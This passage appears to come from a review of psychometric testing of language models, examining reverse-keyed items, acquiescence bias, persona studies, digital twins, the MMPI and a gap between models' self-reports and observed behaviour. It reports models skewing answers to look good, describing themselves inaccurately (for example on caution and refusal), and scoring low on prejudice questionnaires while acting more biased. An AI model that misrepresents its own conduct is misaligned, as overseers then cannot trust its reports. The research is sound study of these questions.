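This method can make reverse-keyed items look worse than they are, because some personas may agree more than others whatever the statement says. An agreeable persona might do this. If agreement rises by 0.2 points for every point of assigned agreeableness, slopes of +1 and −1 become +1.2 and −0.8, and the reverse-keyed items look a third weaker than the forward-keyed ones although they are equally good. Researchers can check for this with items about other traits, since a persona that simply agrees more will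 give higher answers to both "I keep things tidy" and "I leave a mess".

### Personas without a known trait level

In an early study from 2023, Sühr and colleagues used factor analysis to study personas without assigning trait levels. They collected 100 completed questionnaires per setting from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They then ran a principal component analysis with five components and rotated the components so that each item would load strongly on as few as possible.

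In human answers to the BFI-2, each component has high loadings for the items of one trait and low loadings for the rest, and within a trait the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items have opposite signs. None of the three models reproduced the five trait groups in any setting. When the models played personas, only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The separation was even weaker when the researchers replaced the personas with a fixed first answer, and in that setting Llama 2's answers formed only two components.

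Sühr and colleagues concluded that the BFI-2 does not measure in these models what it measures in people, but the personas they used could also explain their result. The descriptions were about hobbies, jobs and favourite foods, with sentences such as "I love to hike", which don't show how neurotic a person is. If the personas hardly differ in neuroticism, no neuroticism component can emerge, however well the model understands the items. A sample of 100 is also small for an analysis of 60 items.

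The same problem affects a later example from *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), which compares the loading of one item in GPT-4 and in people. The item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", should measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that component was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so open-mindedness explains 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in the model's. With 100 questionnaires, chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap.

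The 100 questionnaires all came from one model answering the same questions without personas, at a temperature of 1. Eighteen of the 60 items had to be dropped because their answers never varied. The remaining variation came mostly from random sampling, and it carried forward because the model could see its earlier answers. There is little reason to expect such variation to have a human personality structure. The item is also forward-keyed, so the example has no bearing on whether reversed items work worse than others.

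### Fifty people with known targets

Okada and colleagues come much closer to a known-groups test. They gave each of 50 personas a target value for each Big Five trait, drawn so that the traits had roughly the correlations found in people. For example, conscientious personas tend to be less neurotic (correlation −0.43). They converted each target to one of nine levels and wrote a sentence of matching adjectives, with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" or "extremely". The prompt ended by telling the model to answer as this person would.

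The study tested nine models, three each from OpenAI (GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) and Anthropic (Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5). For every persona, each model rated 60 IPIP statements from 1 to 7, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Thirty-four of the statements are forward-keyed and 26 are reverse-keyed, and only six of the reverse-keyed statements contain "not" or "don't".

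The researchers scored the ratings with a five-dimensional graded response model in which each item depends on only one trait. This model also assumes the traits are uncorrelated, so for ratings it is equivalent to five separate one-dimensional models. The researchers measured success by the correlation, across personas, between the assigned targets and the traits estimated under the honest instruction.

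When the instruction changed from answering honestly to making a good impression, all nine models' scores moved in the desirable direction on all five traits. All 45 shifts were statistically significant, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. So a model given a detailed description of a person can still depart from it when the prompt asks for a good impression.

### Choosing between two equally flattering statements

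To make faking harder, Okada and colleagues also arranged the 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair concern different traits but are about equally desirable. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure", and "Worry about things" is paired with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas". The model marked on a 7-point scale which statement described it better and by how much.

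GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated desirability on a scale from 1 to 9, in 30 rounds each. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. An optimisation program then selected the pairs. Desirability within a pair differs by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most.

The scoring model gives every statement an appeal equal to its discrimination times the persona's trait level. The answer depends on the difference in appeal:

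$$\eta=\frac{a_{\text{right}}\,\theta_{\text{right}}-a_{\text{left}}\,\theta_{\text{left}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A tendency to agree adds the same amount to both statements and cancels out, so this format removes acquiescence without reverse-keyed items. It doesn't remove a preference for the right-hand statement or for the number 7. The researchers randomised which statement appeared on which side so that such a preference wouldn't always favour the same statements.

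With paired statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The assigned personalities were still recognisable, with correlations between targets and estimates of at least 0.50 in most models, although ratings often did better. This may be partly because the models gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues therefore recommend ratings when a model's answers are unlikely to be biased towards looking good, and paired statements when they might be.

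The format itself accounts for part of the drop from 45 to 4. In all 30 pairs, the two statements point toward either the desirable ends of their traits or the undesirable ends. Suppose a model makes its persona more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, open and calm by the same amount. If the two statements in a pair have equal discriminations, their appeal changes equally and the answer stays the same. The format then detects only shifts that favour some traits over others.

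Because of the same arithmetic, a persona with five admirable traits gives the same answers as one that is average on all five. The check against the assigned targets would not necessarily reveal this. Given the correlations between traits that the researchers built into the personas, scores that captured only how each trait compares with the persona's average could still correlate with the targets at about 0.74.

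Pairing a flattering statement with an unflattering one, such as "Respect others" with "Get stressed out easily", would reveal the overall level of the traits, but a model biased toward flattering answers could then pick the flattering statement every time. So the format is useful for comparing traits within one model, but much less useful for telling whether one model is calmer, kinder and more diligent than another.

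### Why good recovery says little about the reversed items

A model that recovers its assigned personality from a questionnaire with 26 reversed items would seem to handle reversed items well. The way Okada and colleagues scored the answers makes this inference weaker than it looks. They set each discrimination to

$$a_j=g_j\,a_j^{+},\qquad a_j^{+}>0$$

where g_j is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. This fixes every item's direction by its key. As in Gilbert and colleagues' log model, an item that all nine models answered backwards would merely look uninformative.

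The traits would still be easy to recover without the reverse-keyed items. Of the 12 neuroticism items, 7 are forward-keyed and 5 are reverse-keyed. If the trait has a variance of 1 and the noise in each answer has a variance of 0.64, the trait estimated from all 12 working items correlates with the target at 0.97. If the models answer all five reverse-keyed items in the wrong direction and the scoring model gives them no weight, the other seven still give a correlation of 0.96.

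A plain sum of the recoded answers would be far more sensitive to the five backward items, which would cancel five of the seven good ones and lower the correlation to 0.59. Researchers usually prefer the more sophisticated score because it gives little weight to bad items, but here the aim is to find those items.

A single model that misread the reversed statements would be easier to notice, because Okada and colleagues estimated one set of item parameters for all nine models and both instructions, from up to 900 completed questionnaires. If the other eight models read the statements correctly, the parameters would mostly reflect their answers, and recovery for the ninth would suffer about as much as it does with a plain sum. But a loss that all models share, or a moderate one in a few of them, would hardly show.

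The paper does not report the estimated discriminations or separate results for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but the researchers have released their data and code. If the files include answers to individual statements, anyone could correlate the raw answers to each item with the assigned target, then average the correlations separately for each kind of item. This requires no latent trait model and no assumption about signs. With 50 personas, a correlation of 0.8 for one item in one model has a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.88, and averaging over 26 reversed items would narrow it further.

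Even a good result could depend on how the personas are described. If the description of someone low in neuroticism contains a word such as "calm", the model can match it directly to "Remain calm under pressure" without reversing anything. The item is harder when the description says "anxious" and the model must infer that the person does not remain calm. A stricter test would describe every persona using only words from one end of the trait, or through events and habits that never name the trait.

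### Digital twins of real people

A researcher can also give a model information about a real person, rather than an invented persona, and have it predict how that person would answer. These simulations are called digital twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested them on data from 2,058 Americans who had filled in the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which has 16 reverse-keyed items. The known disposition is each person's own answers.

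DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b made the predictions. The prompts ranged from age, sex and other demographic facts to a full record with many psychological scales. For Gemma-4-31B, the average correlation between a twin's answer and the person's answer to the same item was 0.13 with demographics alone and 0.49 with the full record. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did.

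To compare how items work in twins and in people, Zhang and Ma drew a network for each group. Each item is a point, and the line between two items is weighted by how strongly their answers go together after accounting for the other items. An item's network loading is the sum of the absolute weights of its lines to other items in its cluster. On this questionnaire, loadings were not equal in any comparison between people and twins, and more than half of the items differed significantly. The twins' loadings were often higher.

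Because the sum uses absolute values, an item that runs in the wrong direction can have as high a loading as one that runs in the right direction. The network loadings could therefore reveal that reversed items are weakly connected to the others, but not that they are backwards. Averaging the published differences by keying, with the full record as input, gives this for two of the models:

| Twins' average loading minus people's | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
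|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +0.05 | +0.01 |

Reverse-keyed items did relatively better in one model and worse in the other. Individual items differed by as much as 0.26 in either direction, so these averages are not evidence that reverse-keyed items generally do worse.

In one of Zhang and Ma's comparisons, the prompts contained only the person's answers to a set of reasoning and decision problems, which say little about personality. The four reverse-keyed Conscientiousness items then formed a separate cluster from the five forward-keyed ones, whereas all nine formed one cluster when the prompts contained the full record. The likely reason is that the twins hardly differed in conscientiousness when the prompts included so little about personality, which left more room for wording to affect the answers. Default models may be similar, since they are given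 no description at all.

A second dataset, with 702 people and the 60-item NEO-FFI, gave somewhat better agreement, with fewer than half of the items having significantly different loadings. Of the seven items that Zhang and Ma identify as recurrent problems across the two questionnaires, five are reverse-keyed. Reverse-keying may be part of the reason, but the people's answers to the NEO-FFI did not separate neatly into five traits either, so some of these items may simply be poor.

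### Pairs of opposite statements in the MMPI

Clinical questionnaires have long included checks for people who agree with everything. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), a test of personality and mental health problems, has 567 statements that the respondent marks true or false. Its True Response Inconsistency scale counts how often someone gives the same answer to a pair of statements with opposite content. A second scale, Variable Response Inconsistency, counts contradictions of any kind.

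Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, gave the MMPI to language models that played 100 everyday characters. They then added a sentence that pushed the character up or down on one of 15 scales. For a strong push toward depression, for example, the sentence was "I negatively evaluate my own prospects and abilities and have no illusions about success". For a weak push it was "I tend to have a passive personal attitude", and for a push in the opposite direction it was "I am a positive person".

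In large instruction-tuned Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models, scores moved in the right direction in 98% to 100% of cases after a strong push and in 95% to 97% after an opposite one. Smaller models were about 2 percentage points less accurate, and models without instruction tuning about 4 points less. The models passed this known-groups test, but it tests whole scales rather than individual items. If nearly all of a scale's items are scored for a "true" answer, the score can move in the right direction even if the few reversed items contribute nothing to the change.

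The consistency scales did flag one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded it from their validity analysis but still reported its scores, which illustrate the effect of this bias well. The scores are scaled so that the language models have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| MMPI scale | Answer that mostly raises the score | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B Instruct |
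|---|---|---|---|
| Cynicism | true | 51 | 62 |
| Type A Behavior | true | 46 | 63 |
| Health Concerns | false | 61 | 43 |
| Lie | false | 54 | 38 |
| Defensiveness | false | 48 | 36 |

The tuned version looks more cynical and driven, less worried about its health, and unusually candid. Vasiliuk and colleagues suggest that tuning may have made the Falcon models' traits more pronounced. A simpler explanation is that the tuned version answers "true" more often, because its scores rose on scales where "true" answers count toward the score and fell on scales where "false" answers do.

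For the remaining models, contradictory answers were a useful warning of unreliable results. Most of these models had a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8, about the same as people. Alpha began to fall once the Variable Response Inconsistency score passed 60, and the results were untrustworthy above 80, the traditional limit for human respondents. Each alpha was calculated across the personas of one model, so a tendency to agree that all of those personas shared would not have inflated it.

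### Training a trait into a model

Researchers can also create known groups without prompts. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's parameters, training data or context and see whether the measurements respond as the theory predicts. A researcher could train several copies of one model on conversations in which the assistant is anxious to varying degrees, and then give each copy a questionnaire without assigning it a persona.

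Training copies of a model to have different personalities would come closer to testing whether items separate *models*. Each copy would answer as itself, with no personality description in the prompt to match against the items. The training conversations would have to avoid the questionnaire's statements, or the copies might just learn the answers.

Training can easily change response bias along with the trait. If the trait changes by Δθ and the bias by Δb, the average answer changes by Δθ + Δb on forward-keyed items and by −Δθ + Δb on reverse-keyed items. Suppose training a model to be anxious raises the forward-keyed average by 0.8 points and lowers the reverse-keyed average by 0.4. The estimated change in the trait is half the difference between the two changes, or 0.6, and the estimated change in bias is half their sum, or 0.2. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give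 0.8 as the estimated change in anxiety.

The same numbers would arise if the bias had not changed and the reversed items responded half as strongly as the others. Items on unrelated traits can also help distinguish these explanations. If the training made the copy more inclined to agree in general, its answers to items about tidiness or art, reversed or not, should also rise by about 0.2.

### From personas back to default models

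Assigning personalities to models can rule out misunderstanding as an explanation for their default answers to reverse-keyed items. Among the 56 models in the study by Meyer and colleagues, those with higher averages on forward-keyed items also tended to have higher averages on reverse-keyed items, which could reflect response bias or a widespread failure to understand reversed statements. If the same models agreed with "I keep my cool" when playing a calm person and disagreed when playing a nervous one, they would evidently understand the statement, and response bias would be the better explanation.

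However, the studies so far tested different models. Most of Meyer and colleagues' models are open and have at most 70 billion parameters, while all nine of Okada and colleagues' models are commercial. GPT-5 can play a calm person convincingly, but a Llama model with 1 billion parameters may not be able to.

Personas also differ from one another far more than default models probably do. Okada and colleagues gave their personas about as much variation as people have. An item can therefore discriminate well among personas and poorly among default models, even if it works the same way in both. A more relevant test would use personas that differ only slightly, such as one who is "a bit" anxious and one who is neither anxious nor calm. The weak pushes in *MindShift* come closer to this.

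A study could give the same personas to many models, then also ask the models to answer as themselves. This would separate how well the reversed items work from how each model uses the scale, which default answers mix up. Within each model, the slopes for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would show whether it applies a description equally well to both. Each model's average answer over all its personas, before recoding, would show how far it leans toward one end of the scale. If the slopes were equal and opposite but the default answers to both kinds of item still rose and fell together across models, the reversed items would be sound, and the models would differ mainly in how they use the scale.

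## Questionnaires written for language models and their match with behaviour

Reverse-keyed items may work poorly on language models because the traits they measure are poorly suited to models. Questions about going to parties or losing one's temper don't apply to a model, but models do seem to differ in how cautious or long-winded they are. If so, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items about caution should rank the models in roughly the same order.

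In a position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue for tests designed for AI systems. They compare giving a human personality test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Models also sometimes give no valid answer to items written for humans. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven human questionnaires in Chinese and English. They got no valid answer to 13% of the items, even after retrying. The share was 36% for extraversion on one questionnaire but below 4% for moral disengagement. The researchers could still identify a model from its pattern of answers and non-answers, although a stable response bias would also help identify it.

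### 300 items about what models do

Contreras wrote a questionnaire about the behaviour of language models for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The questionnaire has 240 statements, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover 12 candidate dimensions, including verbosity, hedging and readiness to refuse. Each dimension has 20 statements, about half of them reverse-keyed. Each of another 60 items describes a situation and offers four possible responses.

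The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation, which produced about 258,000 answers. No model refused more than 0.1% of the time.

The 12 dimensions served only as a guide for writing items. Contreras recoded the reverse-keyed statements, ran a factor analysis on the first 15 rounds of answers, and kept the statements that loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on all others. This left 100 statements in five factors, with Cronbach's alphas from 0.930 to 0.974. The other 15 rounds gave almost the same factors, which is good evidence that the models answer consistently but little evidence of how a new set of models would answer. A stricter statistical model, in which each statement depends on only one factor, fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.53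 against the minimum of 0.90 that Contreras had set in advance.

### Where the reverse-keyed items ended up

Of the 100 surviving statements, 49 are reverse-keyed on the dimension Contreras wrote them for. Their loadings average 0.53 in absolute value, the same as those of the 51 forward-keyed statements. The signs of the loadings are a problem, however, so the equal averages don't settle the matter in favour of reverse-keyed items.

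| Factor | Statements kept | Reverse-keyed | Loadings of reverse-keyed statements | Loadings of forward-keyed statements | Agreeing with any statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 18 | +0.43 to +0.80 | −0.41 to −0.64 | lowers the score |
| Deference | 26 | 17 | +0.44 to +0.62 | −0.42 to −0.61 | lowers the score |
| Guardedness | 16 | 10 | +0.40 to +0.62 | −0.44 to −0.71 | raises the score |
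| Boldness | 10 | 2 | −0.51 and −0.62 | +0.44 to +0.71 | raises the score |
| Verbosity | 19 | 2 | −0.40 and −0.56 | +0.40 to +0.73 | raises the score |

In every factor, the two kinds of statement have opposite signs after recoding. Contreras then flips the scoring of statements with negative loadings, which undoes the effect of the original keys. A model gets a high Responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 statements, and a high Boldness score by agreeing with all ten. (For Guardedness, Contreras also reversed the whole factor, so that a high score means more caution.)

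A negative loading here is therefore not the same as reverse keying. None of the five final scales contains both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. Contreras warns that Boldness and Verbosity kept few statements with negative loadings and are best read as forward-only, but the other three scales are also keyed in only one direction.

The scoring of some pairs of statements looks odd. Agreeing with "I state things plainly without qualifying language" raises a model's Boldness score, and so does agreeing with a statement about adding reminders that individual situations differ, although Contreras wrote the two as opposites on the hedging dimension. To score as responsive, a model has to reject both "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and a statement about following instructions exactly as given.

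Caution is probably the best test, because models could plausibly differ in it. Six forward-keyed statements from the refusal dimension loaded on Guardedness, with absolute loadings of 0.44 to 0.71, but no reverse-keyed statements from that dimension did. Three of the reverse-keyed statements, including one about engaging with sensitive topics when the user has a legitimate reason, loaded on Deference and one loaded on Responsiveness, so their loadings on Guardedness must be below 0.30. The verbosity statements split similarly, with three about giving extra context or background on the Verbosity scale and three about keeping answers short on the Responsiveness scale.

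A model can refuse ambiguous requests and still discuss sensitive topics when the purpose is clear, so these statements are not strict opposites. But if the reverse-keyed statements measured caution nearly as well as the forward-keyed ones, at least some of them should have loaded on the same factor.

### How much could be response bias

A tendency to agree would lower Responsiveness and Deference and raise the other three scores. Two models' published profiles, in standard deviations from the average model, fit this well:

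| | Responsiveness | Deference | Guardedness | Boldness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.56 | +1.55 | −2.54 | −1.64 | −0.43 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | −0.77 | −0.93 | +1.11 | +1.68 | +1.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks responsive, deferential, unguarded, conventional and brief, while MiMo-V2-Pro, a model from Xiaomi, looks the opposite on all five. The same profiles would result if one model gave lower answers than most and the other gave higher ones, regardless of what the statements said. At least eight of the 25 models are on the "agree" side of all five factors or the "disagree" side of all five, compared with the one or two expected if the factors were unrelated.

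Response bias can't fully explain the factors, though, because one general tendency would not sort the statements into five groups. Three of the ten correlations between factor scores are sizeable (−0.64, −0.63 and +0.43), all in the direction that a tendency to agree predicts, but the other seven are at most 0.28 in size. The Deference factor may reflect social desirability more than a tendency to agree. Its statements are mostly flattering, such as "I acknowledge errors directly and move on to the corrected information", and every model's average answer to them is above 4.

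Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the alphas, but reports that the average scores for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements within a factor differ by at most 0.22 points. This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because on a one-sided scale a tendency to agree moves the final scores of both kinds of statement in the same direction and need not create a gap. Even where a gap could appear, models that lean toward agreement and those that lean toward disagreement would partly cancel out in the average.

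The same models also completed the BFI-44, a human Big Five questionnaire. On Extraversion, the five forward-keyed items alone have an alpha of 0.932, but adding the three reverse-keyed items reduces it to 0.167. If those three were pure noise, alpha would still be about 0.74, so they must correlate negatively with the others after recoding. Under the response model of Meyer and colleagues, these two alphas imply a bias share of about 90%, which is also what they found for Extraversion among 56 other respondents on a longer questionnaire.

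Bias seems to matter less on some other traits. Under the same response model, the bias share is at most about 76% for Agreeableness (alpha 0.63), 70% for Conscientiousness (0.72) and 63% for Neuroticism (0.80), even if the answers contain no noise. These limits are lower than the 81–84% in the 56-model study, but they are rough because they assume that all items measure the trait equally well.

Newer and larger models may be part of the reason. Repeated sampling may help as well, but it leaves a stable bias untouched.

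Neither of these explains why the new questionnaire has much higher alphas than the BFI-44 in the same models. Better-chosen traits could explain it, but so could the selection of items. Contreras kept the 100 statements that went together best and scored each one in the direction of its loading. A key set this way can't be wrong in the sample that produced it, whereas a fixed key can be, as it was on Extraversion. Given what happened to the reverse-keyed statements about caution, selection is the more convincing explanation.

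A researcher could run a better test on the published data by correlating the models' average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements in each of the 12 original dimensions, as Meyer and colleagues did. A clearly negative correlation for refusal or verbosity would show that models differ more in the trait than in bias, which the selected scales can't show.

### Comparing self-descriptions with 2,500 responses

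Self-descriptions are more useful if they predict what a model does. Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor. One, a question about when the Roman Empire fell, gives a model the chance to say more than necessary. Another, a request for a realistic thriller scene in which the main character obtains a fake driver's licence, gives a model a reason to be cautious. Each model answered each prompt five times, producing 2,500 responses in total.

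A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses on all five factors. On Guardedness, for example, they rated whether the AI had held back from fully engaging with the request. Half the time, on average, they saw a reversed version of the statement, so the human ratings balance the two wordings, unlike the models' own scales. Three language-model judges also rated the 2,500 responses, but none rated responses from its own developer's models.

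| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

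The average correlation between self-report and human ratings is 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings don't fully explain this low correlation. Even with the noise, the maximum possible correlation is between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor, and the human and model judges agreed reasonably well with each other. Guardedness has the most reliable human ratings, but its correlation with self-report is slightly negative. For example, Llama 4 Maverick describes itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

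Contreras concludes that the mismatch is a property of self-report by language models, since the questionnaire no longer relies on human traits. But models still answer it by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so response bias can still affect their scores. If models knew their own behaviour perfectly but 84% of the systematic variation in their scores came from response bias, as on human questionnaires, the correlation with behaviour would be at most 0.40. Imperfect ratings would reduce it to between 0.22 and 0.31. Response bias of this size could therefore explain most of the mismatch, though probably not all of it.

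Results from the 60 items that describe a situation also suggest that the answer format matters. These items have no "agree" option, and Contreras shuffled the four responses every time. Models' scores on them were unrelated to their scores on the statements about the same dimension (an average correlation of −0.07). Noise may partly explain this lack of correlation, since each dimension has only five such items.

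Another limitation is that most prompts give models little occasion to show the behaviour being measured. A model's answer to a question about the Roman Empire, for example, shows almost nothing about its caution. On the four prompts written for Guardedness, the correlation with self-report rises from −0.14 to 0.35, but on the four for Responsiveness it falls from 0.18 to −0.42. Contreras treats these results only as hypotheses because each is based on a few ratings per model.

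Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings. This is 71% of the highest value that the reliability of the ratings allows, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Much of the correlation comes from GPT-5.4 Nano, which describes itself as by far the least verbose model and has the lowest human rating. The published standardised scores give a correlation of 0.35 for all 25 models and only 0.11 without this one. Self-reported Verbosity hardly predicts how many words a model writes (0.12), but it predicts offers of further help somewhat better (0.35).

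On Responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher with only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the scale works, though the human ratings give little support for it. This is a reason for caution when using one language model to check another. Controlling for the length and formatting of the responses did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. The difference between the judge and human correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras notes that it would not survive a correction for testing five factors.

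Free-text responses have an advantage over many laboratory tasks as a measure of behaviour. Meyer and colleagues found that tasks in which a model chooses between labelled options were, if anything, more sensitive to response bias than questionnaires. If a model tends to choose high numbers on a questionnaire and the last option in a gambling task, the two results can agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to risk. A questionnaire can't reveal the preference for high numbers if it has no reverse-keyed items, as is the case for the 30-item risk questionnaire in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026).

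### Sexism, racism and moral advice

The mismatch is more worrying when the trait is a prejudice. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour on realistic tasks.

In the sexism task, the models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations, and the researchers compared how often stereotypical words appeared. In the racism task, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who introduced themselves as black or white, and the researchers compared the neighbourhoods' income, rent, unemployment and similar figures. In the morality task, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague.

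Scores on the questionnaires correlated about as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), and those with higher authority scores tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women need men's protection (0.43). With only 17 models, though, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.8. A tendency to agree with items regardless of their content could also produce the correlation between authority and benevolent sexism.

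In the 16 models that could do the tasks, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive for all three subjects. On sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to have the lowest scores. Larger models often had lower racism scores than smaller ones from the same family but showed more bias in their housing recommendations.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible, and it would be a form of social desirability, which reverse-keyed items don't remove.

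Unstable answers probably contributed too. When the researchers reversed the order of the response options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items, compared with 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure of behaviour is also flawed, because its list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her work" therefore contains a communal word, while one that praises "his work" does not. This affects only one of five word categories and none of the racism results, but it is a reason to trust the sexism ranking less.

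### Separating self-descriptions and separating behaviour

An item that reliably separates models by their self-descriptions may not separate them by their behaviour. The usual estimate of discrimination measures only differences in self-description, because it defines the trait by the answers to other items on the same questionnaire.

Two items can discriminate equally well on a questionnaire but differ in how they relate to behaviour. Suppose a Guardedness item and a Verbosity item each have a discrimination of 2, which corresponds to a loading of 0.74 on the self-described trait. After correcting for unreliable measurement, Contreras estimates a correlation of −0.18 between self-described and observed guardedness. If the Guardedness item is related to behaviour only through the self-description, its expected correlation with behaviour is 0.74 × −0.18, or −0.13. For the Verbosity item,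 the same calculation gives 0.74 × 0.71, or 0.53, although that figure depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano.

Balanced keying only partly solves this problem, because a model can reject "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", accept its opposite, and still refuse harmless requests. Models can answer a questionnaire consistently in an assigned personality, so they may also be able to answer consistently from an inaccurate picture of themselves.

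To test whether items discriminate for behaviour, a researcher can repeat the persona analysis with each model's rated caution in place of the assigned trait level, and check whether forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items have slopes of opposite sign. Contreras's data would allow this for all 240 statements, including those that the selection removed. But with 25 models, the observed correlation between an item and behaviour could easily fall anywhere between −0.4 and +0.4 even if the true correlation were zero.
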